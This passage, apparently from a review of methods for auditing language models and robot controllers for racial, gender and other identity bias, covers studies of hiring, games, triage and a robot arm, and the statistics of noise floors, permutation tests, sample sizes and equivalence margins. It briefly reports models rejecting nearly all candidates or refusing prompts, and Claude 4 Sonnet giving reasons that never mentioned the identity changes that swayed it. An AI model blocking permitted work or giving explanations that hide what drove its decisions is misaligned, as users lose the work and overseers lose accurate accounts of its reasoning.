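Three other audits used written scenarios less similar to the guard robot scenario. Korpan (2025), in *Encoding Inequity*, told ChatGPT-4o that it was a caregiving robot for a person described by one of 138 labels, such as "Bangladeshi person" or "person with dementia", and asked it to describe its characteristics, its duties and a typical scene. Korpan scored the text for length, sentence structure and emotional tone. The average tone was less positive for disability labels (0.125) than for age labels or labels of race and nationality (both 0.153).

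The difference in tone was statistically significant, but it is weak evidence of worse care. A description that mentions pain or memory loss may score lower than one about family recipes, even if the robot would help both people equally well. The model never had to choose an action, so the study can't show whether the robot would arrive later or do less for some people than for others.

In the crowd-sourced audit by Alexander and colleagues, the models chose actions, but as characters with a given race, gender or political leaning. The researchers took everyday activities from a US government survey of how people spend their time, searched 804 combinations of activity and type of identity, and found the 506 scenarios with significant disparities described earlier. GPT-5.4 wrote 20 characters for each group, and in almost half of the scenarios every character in at least one group chose the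 same action. For example, every non-binary character made their own name tag instead of taking a printed one.

Alexander and colleagues repeated 306 of the scenarios on two other models. The groups came out in the same order as with GPT-5.4 in 93% of them on Gemini 3.8 Flash and 94% on Qwen3.8-Max. This agreement may overstate how similar the models are, because all three used the same characters. If GPT-5.4 wrote stereotypes into the character sketches, the other two could have reproduced the disparity just by staying in character.

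In *FAIRGAMER*, Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested models that play characters in video games. Both the model's character and the character it meets have an identity, which makes the test more like the guard robot's situation. The model sets a discount for a customer, divides 100 action points among teammates, or chooses whether to cooperate with a rival, raid them or stay neutral. Shi and colleagues varied race, age, nationality and occupation in each of these three kinds of decision, making 12 tasks, and asked each question ten times.

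They combined the results into a fairness score:

score = 1 / (1 + log(1 + s/m))

Here *s* is the overall spread of a model's decisions across pairs of identities, and *m* is the size of its average decision. A model that treats every pair alike scores 100%. Among the seven models, Grok-4-Fast had the lowest average score (76.9%) and the small open model LLaMA-3.1-8B had the highest (85.9%). If the logarithm is natural, *s* is roughly 35% of *m* for Grok-4-Fast and 18% for LLaMA-3.1-8B.

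The ranking is fragile. Rewording the prompts moved DeepSeek-V3.2's scores by up to 10%, about as much as the gap between the best and worst averages. When Shi and colleagues asked the questions in Chinese, GPT-4.1 ranked last instead of Grok-4-Fast. Their abstract says that larger models are more biased, but the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 84.9%, only one point below the 8-billion-parameter version.

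The score also doesn't show which group did worse, and it changes a lot with the task. When identities differed by race, Grok-4-Fast scored 93.9% for dividing points and 63.7% for dealing with rivals. Competition may well bring out more bias, as Shi and colleagues conclude, but part of the gap could come from how the score is calculated, because switching between "raid" and "cooperate" is a larger change than moving a few points between teammates.

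Shi and colleagues left out Anthropic's Claude models because they often refused the prompts. But a refusal to treat someone differently because of their race may be what an auditor hopes to see, so an audit of a robot should record refusals as an outcome, along with what the robot does next.

### Labels and names as identity cues

A prompt about "a Black person" makes it obvious what the researcher is studying. A model trained to avoid offence may detect the test and answer carefully, then behave differently when it infers the same fact from a photograph or a name. A label can also exaggerate bias. In the security prompt, the label is the only information about the person, so a model that has to give a rating can base it only on the label.

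The police dispatch audit included calls about "a Black man" but none about "a white man", so any difference might come from the word "Black" or from the caller mentioning race at all. For gender, the audit did compare two labelled versions, one with a man and one with a woman.

Names signal identity less conspicuously than explicit labels, and many real systems receive names as input. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan made this approach famous by sending employers matched résumés under names such as Emily, Greg, Lakisha and Jamal. But names also suggest class, so a guard robot that detains a visitor named Jamal and lets one named Greg pass may be reacting to an association with poverty rather than race. A tester can reduce this problem by giving both visitors the same job title and using many names that people judge to be similar in class.

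Some cues combine several traits, which makes the results hard to interpret. *Fairness risk and its privacy-enabled solution in AI-driven robotic applications* (2026) describes a test in which a vision-language model chose a robot's path through a building for "Tom, 25 years old, Asian" or "Mary, 55 years old, American". If the paths differ, the cause could be gender, age, origin or some combination, and a shorter route for an older person might be reasonable.

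In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had models screen résumés that mentioned either a historically Black college or a mostly white one of similar standing in the same city. Several models favoured the résumés with the historically Black college. Colleges also suggest prestige and region, so the researchers tested whether the models were inferring race from this indirect cue. They used a separate set of examples to find the direction in which a model's internal activity differs between Black and white people, then shifted the activity to the midpoint. This removed most of the gap between colleges, which suggests that the models had inferred race. The evidence isn't conclusive, since the same direction might also carry class associations.

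### Can a test change only race?

The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann rejects the idea behind such comparisons. In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination* (2019), she argues that nobody could switch a person's race while leaving the rest of the person unchanged. Being Black in America consists partly of a history, a position in society and the meanings that other people attach to one's appearance. There would be little reason to expect skin colour to affect anybody's decision without these, but once they are included, two people of different races differ in far more than one respect. On this view, calling a decision discriminatory requires an account of what race means in a society and why it is wrong to act on it, which a difference between two outcomes can't provide.

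Defenders of matched tests can accept much of this and make a narrower claim. *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics* (James Greiner and Donald Rubin, 2011) proposes that researchers study how *perceived* race affects a decision-maker. The tester changes a signal of race and sees whether the decision changes, without having to imagine the same person living as a member of another race.

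This claim is easier to defend for a language model than for a human employer. The model receives only text, all of which the tester controls. The same model can also judge each version without remembering the other. If it reliably detains the visitor under one name but not the other, the name caused the difference, regardless of what race is.

Kohler-Hausmann's objection still matters for how an auditor describes the result. Two words for the same group can have different effects, which should not happen if race were a single variable. In the tests by Azeem and colleagues, GPT-3.5 predicted a dirty office for a "Gypsy" person but not for a "Romani" one. In the hotel scenario, it favoured white guests over "African-American" guests, but "Black" guests over white ones. An auditor should therefore use several labels and names for each group, report the results for each separately, and claim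 only to have measured the effect of those cues.

The objection also complicates the advice to hold class constant. If a model treats people with Black names worse partly because it associates those names with poverty, giving everyone the same job title may remove part of the discrimination the auditor is looking for. The best solution is to run the test both without job titles, to learn whether people with those names get worse treatment, and with job titles, to learn how much of the gap remains when the model has direct evidence about class.

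### How realistic detail changes the result

Karvonen and Marks also compared simple prompts with realistic ones. The models decided whether to interview job candidates, and every prompt told them not to discriminate. With simple prompts, the interview rates for Black and white candidates differed by about 2 percentage points at most. When the researchers added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page, the gap for the open model Mistral Small 24B grew from 2 to 11 points. Across all the models and settings, gaps reached 12 points and consistently favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

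When GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered only yes or no, information about Meta produced racial gaps of 6 to 9 points. The gaps disappeared when the models reasoned before answering, then returned when the prompt limited acceptances to the top 10% of candidates. Removing the diversity language taken from Meta's careers page made little difference, which suggests that it was not the main reason for the direction of the bias.

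The models' stated reasons did not help detect any of this. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the researchers changed the candidate's identity, but its reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

These are hiring decisions by models from 2024 and 2025, so the size and direction of the gaps may not carry over to robots, but the warning about method still applies. A model might show no disparity when given a one-sentence prompt about a visitor, but show one after reading the building's security policy, the night's incident log and an instruction to be strict. Detail can also remove a disparity, as when a dispatcher's message removed students' racial bias in the shooting task. This is another reason to copy the deployed robot's full prompt and to look for disparities in both directions.

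They should also check how often the model accepts people overall. In the selective version of the hiring test, Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone, so Karvonen and Marks had to use an older Claude model instead. A test can't reveal a gap between groups if the model rejects everyone. Likewise, a guard robot that detains every visitor in a test will appear even-handed.

### Tasks without a correct answer

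Most of these prompts don't contain the facts needed to make one answer correct. There is no correct facial expression for greeting an Iraqi person, and no correct choice between two hotel guests described only by identity. A tester can measure a disparity in such tasks but can't count hits and false alarms, and so can't calculate d′ or c. When Mistral rates Palestinian people as riskier than Japanese people, we can't tell whether it would detain more innocent Palestinians, miss more Japanese intruders, or both.

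Even full information may not settle who should get help first. Ng (2026), in *Designing for Disagreement*, points out that reasonable rules conflict, such as helping the most urgent case first, serving people in the order they arrived or starting with the most vulnerable. Asking the public may not settle it either. When Alexander and colleagues showed participants the same pairs of disparities, the participants agreed on which one more deserved review only 53% of the time, barely more than chance.

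A tester can get around this by putting the rule in the prompt. In Ng's example, a tourist asks a station robot for directions and, moments later, a distressed person who has lost a wallet asks it for help. The robot should help the distressed person first if staff have told it to prioritize urgent needs, or the tourist first if they have told it to follow the queue. The tester can then keep the rule fixed, swap the two people's identities, and count how often the robot breaks the rule for each group.

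Another solution is to use experts' answers as the reference. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026) compared language models' urgency ratings of emergency patients with hospital staff's ratings. Even the most accurate model, Gemini-3-Flash, matched the staff's rating exactly only 44% of the time. Its most obvious failing, which was visible without comparing men and women, was that it put only 1.6% of patients in the most urgent category, compared with 17% in the staff's ratings. Changing the patient's gender altered about 12% of its ratings. With staff ratings as the reference, researchers can count errors separately for each group, but any bias in those ratings will affect the counts.

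### From a chosen option to a movement

The option a model chooses in a written scenario may not be the action a robot would take. SayCan multiplies the language model's probability for each action by the robot's estimated chance of completing it, and the robot takes the action with the highest product. Suppose the model gives "ask Anna" a probability of 0.55 and "ask Ben" 0.45. If the robot has a 60% chance of reaching Anna and an 80% chance of reaching Ben, the products are 0.33 and 0.36, so it asks Ben. If it can reach both equally easily, it asks Anna every time. Whether the 10-point preference in the text changes the robot's behaviour therefore depends on how easily the robot can reach each person.

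The robot must also know the person's identity for these preferences to matter. Azeem and colleagues assumed that it might learn this from conversation or computer vision, or that designers might deliberately include it in the prompt. A robot could plausibly learn someone's age or that they use a wheelchair, but a patrol robot will rarely know whether a stranger is an atheist. Before running thousands of written scenarios, an auditor should find out which identity cues reach the planner and test those first.

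## Separating group differences from model noise

Models often give different answers to the same prompt, so a difference between the responses to two names may be due to chance. Before interpreting such a difference, an auditor has to measure the noise floor, which is how much the model's outputs vary when the input stays the same.

AgentFairBench, a benchmark from June 2026, is a useful example because Morla and colleagues found a statistical error in their first draft and worked out how to fix it. They wrote 48 short profiles of imaginary job candidates, loan applicants and emergency patients, with no names, ages or pronouns. They gave each profile six names in turn, coded as white, Black or Hispanic and as male or female. For each version, a model made a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to interview the candidate, and gave a score. Some prompts told the model to decide directly. Others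 told it to reason first, to imagine a debate between an advocate and a sceptic, or to say whether it wanted more information. Three Claude models (Haiku, Sonnet and Fable) and the small open model Llama 3.1 8B made 7,909 decisions.

The benchmark involved no tool use or physical movement. Models that asked for more information made their decisions without receiving any. The benchmark provides no direct evidence about robots, so its value here is statistical.

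### Six groups spread further apart than two runs

In the first draft, Morla and colleagues measured disparity as the highest score among the six groups minus the lowest, averaged over the profiles. They divided this by the average difference between two runs on identical input and got about 2.4, which they read as a substantial disparity.

Suppose scores from repeated calls vary with a standard deviation of 5 points and names have no effect. Two runs will differ by 5.6 points on average, but the gap between the highest and lowest of six group scores will average 12.7 points, because six scores are more likely than two to include an unusually high or low one.

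The general formula follows from a simple observation. Let F(x) be the probability that a score is at or below x. The value x lies between the lowest and highest of k scores unless all k fall on the same side of it, which leaves a probability of 1 − F(x)^k − (1 − F(x))^k. Adding this up over all values of x gives the average range:

E[range of k scores] = ∫ [1 − F(x)^k − (1 − F(x))^k] dx

For normally distributed noise, the average range is 1.128 standard deviations for two scores and 2.534 for six. The range for six is therefore 2.25 times the range for two, however large the noise is, so nearly all of the 2.4 ratio in the first draft was an artefact of comparing six scores with two.

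| Number of groups | Average range with no bias (noise of 5 points) | Ratio to two runs | Chance that yes-or-no decisions disagree (each 10% likely to be "yes") |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.6 | 1.00 | 18% |
| 3 | 8.5 | 1.50 | 27% |
| 4 | 10.3 | 1.82 | 34% |
| 6 | 12.7 | 2.25 | 47% |
| 10 | 15.4 | 2.73 | 65% |

The last column shows that yes-or-no decisions have the same problem. If a robot detains 10% of visitors at random, two runs on one visitor will disagree 18% of the time, but the decisions on six versions of that visitor will include at least one disagreement 47% of the time.

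A similar error affects the gap between the best-treated and worst-treated group, which fairness audits often report. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed that sampling noise inflates this gap and several related measures, especially when some groups are small. Suppose the guard robot wrongly detains 10% of employees from each of six groups, and a tester runs 100 employee scenarios per group. Each group's measured rate has a standard error of 3 points, so the gap between the highest and lowest rates will average about 7.6 points even though the robot is fair. Lum and colleagues propose using the variance between the groups' rates instead, and subtracting the part that sampling noise would produce. Without such a correction, a model tested on ten small groups will tend to look worse than an equally fair model tested on three large ones.

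### A noise floor for six groups

For a fair comparison with the six real groups, Morla and colleagues built a noise floor by simulating six groups that differ only by noise. They called the model two or three times on each version of a profile and recorded how far each score fell from that version's average. Then they drew six of these deviations at random, one for each simulated group, and took the range. They scaled the draws to each profile's noise level, because some profiles produced much steadier scores than others. Dividing the real range by the average simulated range gives a ratio that should be close to 1 if the names don't matter.

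Across 40 combinations of model, domain and prompt, 32 ratios were above 1 under the old comparison, but only 10 were above 1 with the six-group floor.

The ratio is unreliable when a model's scores hardly vary. Llama, which ran at a temperature of zero, gave the same score on 97% of repeated calls, compared with 35% for Haiku. Dividing by a noise floor close to zero can turn a trivial difference into an enormous ratio, and the ratio is undefined when the floor is exactly zero. Testing a model this consistent therefore requires a method that doesn't depend on a noise floor.

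### Shuffling the group labels

If names have no effect, the six scores for a profile could just as easily have gone to the six groups in any other order. A tester can use this to see what chance alone would produce. The tester shuffles the group labels within each profile, calculates a measure of disparity, and repeats this thousands of times. The p-value is:

p = (1 + number of shuffles with a disparity at least as large as the real one) / (1 + number of shuffles)

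Shuffling within profiles keeps strong candidates from being compared with weak ones. The test also works for any distribution of noise.

However, the measure can't be the average range. Suppose one profile's six scores are 61, 64, 66, 67, 70 and 72. The range is 11 however the tester rearranges the labels. The same is true of every other profile, so every shuffle produces the same average range as the real data. The p-value is therefore always 1, even if the model takes 30 points off every Black candidate's score.

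Morla and colleagues instead averaged each group's scores across all the profiles and measured the gap between the highest and lowest averages. If one group keeps getting the lowest score, shuffling spreads those low scores among all six groups, which shrinks the gap.

The ratio and the shuffling test can disagree. If a model's scores vary widely and a different group scores lowest each time, the ratio may be high even though the shuffling result is not significant. A small penalty to the same group on every profile can produce a low ratio and a significant shuffling result.

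### What AgentFairBench found

The main analysis covered 34 combinations of model, domain and prompt, of which 23 had a stable noise floor. The median ratio among those 23 was 0.88. Only two, both with Llama, had a plausible range entirely above 1, and the shuffling test found no consistent order of groups in either. In eleven combinations, the plausible range was entirely below 1. Noise alone should give ratios of about 1, so the noise floor was probably somewhat too high in those cases, which would make real disparities harder to see.

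The shuffling test found significant differences in four combinations after correction for the number of tests. All four were in hiring: Sonnet and Llama when they decided directly, and Sonnet and Fable when they imagined a debate. White-male-coded names scored lowest in all four. The gap between the highest and lowest groups was only 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100.

The decisions differed in the same direction in one of these combinations. When Sonnet decided directly, it chose to interview candidates with white-male-coded names in 24 of 48 decisions (50%) and those with Black-female-coded names in 31 of 48 (65%). The ratio of these rates is 0.77, below the 0.8 threshold that American regulators use to screen for adverse impact. But one fewer interview for the Black-female-coded names would have raised the ratio to 0.8.

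The direction of the effect is less certain than its appearance in all four combinations suggests. The shuffling test can show that the labels matter, but not which group is worst off. In one of two results that narrowly missed significance, Haiku scored Black-male-coded names lowest, by a larger gap than in any significant result. Morla and colleagues put more weight on white-male-coded names coming last in both the original 12 hiring profiles and the 12 they added later. Their p-value for this, 0.028 (1 in 36), is the chance that a group named in advance would come last both times. But nobody had named white men in advance, and the chance that *some* group would come last both times is 1 in 6.

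Morla and colleagues list other limits. Three of the four models come from one company, the profiles are synthetic, and the names signal class as well as race. With five names per group, they can't separate the effect of a group from the effect of particular names. The clinician who reviewed the emergency profiles objected that a yes-or-no decision fits triage badly, because triage sets priorities and doesn't turn patients away. The hiring test had only a 66% chance of detecting a moderate effect (half the standard deviation of the noise). For a follow-up, they recommend 36 profiles with three calls for each version.

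Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, ran a larger audit on some of the same profiles. They used 40 names and five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and made 40,726 requests. None of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction. In hiring, the models rated candidates with Black-coded names about 0.05 points higher than those with white-coded names on a five-point scale, with a plausible range from almost zero to 0.09. The models may therefore favor candidates with Black-coded names, but only very slightly. Because the two audits share some profiles, quirks in those profiles could affect both results.

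### Noise in yes-or-no actions

A guard robot usually outputs an action rather than a score, and noise affects actions too. In *Instability Floors* (2026), Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues gave a simulated clinical agent 16 written patient cases and ran each one ten times without changing anything. The agent's yes-or-no actions differed in 8.7% of pairs of runs. The figure was 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs, a decision for which the prompt gave no criteria. Across six models, the overall figure ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, and neither the company nor the model's size predicted it. An auditor therefore has to measure how often each action changes between identical runs of the agent being tested.

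Many audits report a flip rate, the share of scenarios in which changing the identity cue changes the action. This turns out to be a poor way to find small disparities. Suppose that in a given scenario the robot detains a visitor from group A with probability p and one from group B with probability q. The two decisions differ with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Two runs with the visitor from A differ with probability 2p(1 − p), and two runs with the visitor from B with probability 2q(1 − q). A little algebra gives:

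flip rate = average of the two noise floors + (p − q)²

If p is 30% and q is 40%, the noise floors are 42% and 48%, which average 45%, and the flip rate is 46%. The 10-point difference in detention rates puts the flip rate only one point above the average noise floor. So a flip rate close to the noise floor isn't evidence that the agent is fair.

Counting the flips in each direction works much better. In this example, the robot detains only the visitor from A in 18% of scenarios and only the visitor from B in 28%, so 500 scenarios would give about 90 flips against A and 140 against B. If identity made no difference, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, and a split this uneven would happen by chance in only about one in a thousand audits. This method, called McNemar's test, needs one run per version, but it can miss a bias that harms A in some scenarios and B in others.

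Setting the temperature to zero doesn't always remove model noise. Bellibatlu and colleagues found that it removed all disagreement in three of four models running on their own computer, but a model they reached through a company's servers still gave conflicting answers in 2.3% of pairs. Setting the temperature to zero also changes the agent's behavior, because a tiny shift in probability that hardly matters when the agent samples its actions can then decide the outcome every time.

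### How many scenarios a rare error needs

A robot that wrongly detains 2% of employees from one group and 1% from another treats the first group twice as badly, but a small test can easily miss the difference because both rates are low. With 200 employee scenarios per group, the tester would expect four wrongful detentions in one group and two in the other, and chance often produces a gap of that size even when the robot treats both groups the same.

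The number of scenarios needed per group is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and 0.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting the difference. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, includes this kind of calculation.

| False-alarm rates | Harmless scenarios needed per group |
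|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | 200 |
| 5% and 10% | 430 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | 23,500 |

One rate is double the other in every row, but the rarer the error, the more scenarios the tester needs. Even if the robot makes no false alarms in 300 scenarios, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 1%.

Matched sets can reduce the number of scenarios needed. Suppose the robot behaves consistently and wrongly detains the person from B in every scenario where it wrongly detains the person from A. Whenever its decisions differ, only the person from B is detained, so about 800 scenarios are enough to tell a 1% wrongful detention rate for A from a 2% rate for B. If the errors are mostly random noise, matching reduces the number of scenarios very little.

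Harder scenarios produce more errors, so the tester needs fewer of them, but the tester then has to weight the results by how common such scenarios are in the real lobby.

### When almost any difference is significant

Very large tests have the opposite problem, because they can make small differences statistically significant. Suppose a tester runs a million employee scenarios for each group and finds false-alarm rates of 1.00% and 1.04%. The p-value is about 0.005, but the difference is four extra wrongful detentions per 10,000 employees. A million scenarios is feasible in simulation, where one robot experiment reached 1.3 million trials.

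Four extra detentions might still matter if the robot meets millions of people a year. An auditor can't tell whether they do from the p-value, because it depends on the size of the test as well as the size of the bias. The auditor should report the difference itself, with its plausible range, in units such as wrongful detentions per 10,000 people.

### Scenarios and wordings are samples too

A million trials may also contain much less information than expected if many of them repeat the same questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends treating the questions in a test as a sample from all the questions the tester could have asked. Uncertainty then comes from both the choice of questions and the randomness of the answers, and repeating the same questions reduces only the latter.

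Suppose a tester writes 20 lobby scenarios and runs each one 100 times for each group, with false-alarm rates near 15%. If the tester treats all 2,000 runs per group as independent, the gap between groups has a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points. But if the true gap varies between scenarios with a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error is at least 20/√20, or 4.5 points, however many times the tester repeats them. Miller found the same problem in real tests, where accounting for questions that shared a passage of text made the standard error up to three times as large.

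Some repetition is still worthwhile. In one of Miller's worked examples, asking each question twice instead of once reduces the variance by a third, but no amount of repetition can reduce it by more than two thirds. Repetition is useless for a robot that always does the same thing in the same scenario. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) describes the same situation in car insurance, where identical customers always get identical quotes, so the uncertainty comes from which customers the auditor happens to include. Standard formulas assume a different source of error, and correcting this in data from 34 Illinois insurers changed some standard errors by a factor of up to 2.6.

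Bellibatlu and colleagues found that results from only a few scenarios can be misleading. With four patient cases, they estimated the noise floor at 13.6%, and two of the six actions seemed never to vary. With sixteen cases, the estimate fell to 8.7%.

Researchers also choose how to word each question, and the wording can affect the answer. *Ask Me Again Differently* (Malik, Abdullah and colleagues, 2025) introduced GRAS, a test in which vision-language models are shown photographs of faces and asked whether the person has traits such as "honest" or "greedy". The researchers worded each question in five ways, including "Is the person in the image honest?" and "Does the person look honest?". Five models answered 2.5 million questions each, and their probability of answering "Yes" changed significantly with the wording. One model gave different answers to the five versions for the same photograph.

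Malik and colleagues sensibly conclude that an audit of bias should never rely on one wording, but their main analysis compares how often models answer "Yes" under each wording. A wording could make "Yes" more likely for everyone without changing the gap between groups. To find out whether wording changes the bias, a tester has to compare the size of that gap across wordings.

Vohra and Ravikiran made that comparison for hiring and found that wording had almost no effect on the gap between Black-coded and white-coded names. In their first attempt, the models rated Black-coded names 0.32 points lower with one reworded prompt, but the schedule for this part of the audit had attached those names to weaker applications. When the researchers compared the groups on the same applications, the effect shrank to 0.01 points. A tester who reduces the number of scenarios to make room for more wordings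 still needs to include every group in every remaining scenario.

For the guard robot, this means writing hundreds of scenarios and several prompt wordings, and running each combination a few times. A tester can then estimate uncertainty by resampling whole scenarios rather than individual runs. If the deployed robot will always use one fixed prompt, the main test should use that wording, and the tester can use the others to check whether the result would hold if the prompt changed.

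### Correcting for many comparisons

When each test is run at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is about 23% with five independent tests and 83% with 34, the number in AgentFairBench. An audit of a robot can easily involve more. Six groups make 15 pairs, and comparing each pair on three measures in four contexts takes 180 tests, of which about nine would be significant by chance.

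The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 34 tests and a significance level of 0.05, a p-value has to be below about 0.0015 to count as significant. This makes even one false positive unlikely, but it also misses many real effects.

Morla and colleagues used a less strict method called Benjamini–Hochberg. The tester ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05 × 1/34, the second with 0.05 × 2/34, and so on. The last p-value below its limit counts as significant, and so do all those ranked before it. If the tests are independent, no more than 5% of the significant results should be false positives on average. The fourth-smallest p-value in AgentFairBench was about 0.005, just under its limit of 0.0059. The Bonferroni correction would have counted only the three smaller ones as significant.

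The answer also depends on which tests are on the list. Morla and colleagues had planned to include every test, but they later noticed that some hiring results appeared twice, once with 12 profiles and once with 24, and removed the duplicates. Under the original plan, six results would have survived instead of four. They reported both numbers, so readers can judge how much the choice mattered. Tests that researchers run but don't report also belong on the list, including any that come from changing the outcome measure, as in the shooting studies.

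GRAS doesn't correct for testing each trait with five wordings. Its bias score, from 0 to 100, counts the traits on which a model treats groups differently, averaged over gender, race, age and skin tone. A trait counts if any of the five wordings gives a p-value of 0.05 or less. An unbiased model could therefore score as high as 23 if the wordings gave independent results. The five models scored between 98 and 100, so false positives can't explain the results. But the score doesn't show how large the differences are. With about 1,800 photographs of each gender, a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation would usually be significant and would count as much as a difference ten times larger.

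### Supporting a claim of no difference

*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) points out, in a different context, that failing to find a difference isn't evidence that two things are equivalent, because a small enough test can't detect anything. So a company that tests its robot on 50 scenarios per group and finds no significant disparity hasn't shown that the robot is fair.

An equivalence test reverses the usual burden of proof by requiring evidence that any difference between groups is small. Before the test, the auditor chooses a margin, the largest acceptable difference. To test whether the data rule out a larger difference in either direction, the auditor calculates a 90% confidence interval for the difference and checks that all of it lies within the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the method uses two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level.

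Huang and Hooker recommend three possible verdicts: pass, fail and insufficient information. Suppose the margin for the guard robot is 1 percentage point. In 300 employee scenarios per group, it wrongly detains three people from group A and six from group B. The difference is 1 point, but the interval runs from −0.6 to 2.6, which extends past the margin, so the verdict is insufficient information. In 20,000 scenarios per group, it detains 200 people from A and 260 from B. The difference is now statistically significant, but the whole interval, from about 0.1 to 0.5 points, is within the margin, so the robot passes.

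Passing an equivalence test can take a lot of data. If the true false-alarm rate is 1% for both groups, the auditor needs about 1,700 scenarios per group for an 80% chance of passing with a margin of 1 percentage point. Halving the margin raises this to about 6,800.

Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether group differences were smaller than margins taken from differences reported in an earlier benchmark on charitable aid. Hiring scores passed, because the margin was 0.090 points and the data ruled out any difference above 0.084. When the models ranked four job candidates together, the margin was 0.067 positions, and the first results were too uncertain to rule out a difference that large. After expanding the data to five times the original amount, the researchers could rule out any difference above 0.052. They disclosed that they had decided to collect more data after seeing the first result.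 The rankings for loans and emergency patients remained too uncertain to judge.

They also planted disparities of known size in the emergency rankings to test whether their method could detect them. It reliably detected shifts of 0.25 and 0.50 positions, but not 0.05 or 0.10, which are closer to the sizes in dispute. An auditor of the guard robot could do the same by altering some of its recorded decisions to disadvantage one group and checking whether the analysis detects the change.

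A margin taken from earlier research can only show that a disparity is smaller than one found before. For a robot that can detain people, the margin should be based on the harm a disparity would cause. If the robot checks 10,000 employees from one group each year, a margin of 1 percentage point would allow up to 100 extra wrongful detentions in that group. The people who might be detained have a better claim than the company selling the robot to decide whether that is acceptable.

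## Tests in which the agent sees people

In the written scenarios, the tester tells the model who a person is. A robot with a camera has to work from pictures, in which skin tone varies together with clothes, distance and light, so it is harder for the tester to change only the identity cue. The robot may also fail to notice the person at all.

### A robot arm and photographs of faces

In *Robots Enact Malignant Stereotypes* (2022), Hundt, Agnew and colleagues ran what they believed was the first experiment of this kind. They tested CLIPort, a published controller for robot arms. It uses CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images to captions, to help decide which object an instruction refers to and where to put it.

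The researchers placed two blocks near a cardboard box in front of a simulated robot arm. Each block had one person's passport-style photograph on every side, and the two people differed in race, gender or both. The photographs showed 597 volunteers who had stated their own race and sex. The arm received a command such as "pack the doctor block in the brown box" and could make up to three moves. The researchers ran 1.3 million trials using 62 commands, which included occupations, races, colours, slurs and words such as "criminal".

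This table shows how often the arm put each group's blocks in the box, averaged over all the commands.

| Group | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 49.1% | 43.5% |
| White | 49.0% | 44.5% |
| Latino | 48.6% | 40.8% |
| Black | 46.5% | 37.5% |

Overall, the arm placed 48.8% of the men's blocks and 41.6% of the women's. The paper's text rounds these figures to 50% and 40%, which makes the gap look larger than it was.

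Part of the apparent white advantage in the racial averages is a male advantage. Hundt and colleagues give 48.6% for white faces, 46.3% for Asian, 44.7% for Latino and 42.0% for Black. An even mix of white men (49.0%) and white women (44.5%) would average about 46.8%, so the reported 48.6% is possible only if roughly nine in ten of the white faces were men's. The other averages fit an even split. Comparisons within one gender avoid this problem, and in those, Black women are still well behind all other women.

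Because the average placement rate combines commands such as "doctor" and "criminal", a high rate is neither good nor bad in itself. It mainly shows how readily the arm picked up blocks with faces from that group. To look for specific stereotypes, Hundt and colleagues expressed each group's rate as a percentage of the white men's rate for the same command. For Black women, this rose from 80% for "pack the block" to 100% for the "homemaker" block. For white women, it fell from 96% to 84% when the command asked for the "doctor" block. Both changes were statistically significant.

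The paper also reports that the arm chose Black men about 10% more often when the command asked for a "criminal". The rate rose from 97% to 106%, with a p-value of 0.10, so the change could easily be due to chance. The same is true of the increase for Latino men when the command asked for a "janitor" (99% to 104%, with a p-value of 0.11).

#### Counting every significant difference

Hundt and colleagues define discriminatory behaviour as any statistically significant difference in the robot's actions between groups. They found such a difference in 27 of the 28 pairs of groups. By this definition, the gap of 11.7 percentage points between Black women and Asian men counts the same as the gap of less than half a point between Latino and white men. Because a test with over a million trials can detect very small differences, the size of each gap is much more informative than the number of pairs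 with a significant difference.

The definition does have the advantage that researchers can't excuse a gap after seeing it. But it also leaves no room for justified differences.

#### A robot that refuses to move

A passport photograph doesn't show whether somebody is a doctor or a criminal, so Hundt and colleagues argue that the robot should refuse nearly all of these commands. They scored it by the share of trials in which it moved neither block, and CLIPort scored 33%. Any robot that doesn't move would score 100% on this measure, including one with its emergency stop pressed.

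It is fair to criticize engineers for usually rewarding a robot for completing an instruction, even when it should do nothing. But the score doesn't distinguish refusing from failing. CLIPort had no special ability to refuse, so in many of the 33% of cases it may have simply missed the blocks.

Doing nothing is also a poor standard for tasks with a correct answer. A guard robot that never moves raises no false alarms, but it lets every intruder through, and a rescue robot that never moves helps nobody. A better test would mix commands that the robot should refuse with ordinary ones, such as "pack the red block", and count refusals of each kind. A robot that does nothing would then fail on the ordinary commands.

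No published study appears to have repeated the experiment with a newer robot controller. Later researchers have mostly tested the language and vision-language models that choose a robot's actions, and some of these tests use images that don't show people. In *Fairness risk and its privacy-enabled solution in AI-driven robotic applications*, researchers gave three OpenAI models a map, described two staff members only in text, and asked which of them a robot should bring a confidential document to. Over 100 runs, the models consistently chose the 55-year-old American woman over the 25-year-old Asian man, though both offices were equally far away. When the researchers randomly altered the identity details, the choices became more even, which suggests that those details had influenced them.

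### Whether a car stops for a pedestrian

In August 2026, Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues released a benchmark called FairYield in *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding*. Field studies had found that some human drivers yield less often to Black pedestrians, and the researchers wanted to know whether models do the same. Half of the benchmark uses written scenes and the other half uses photographs.

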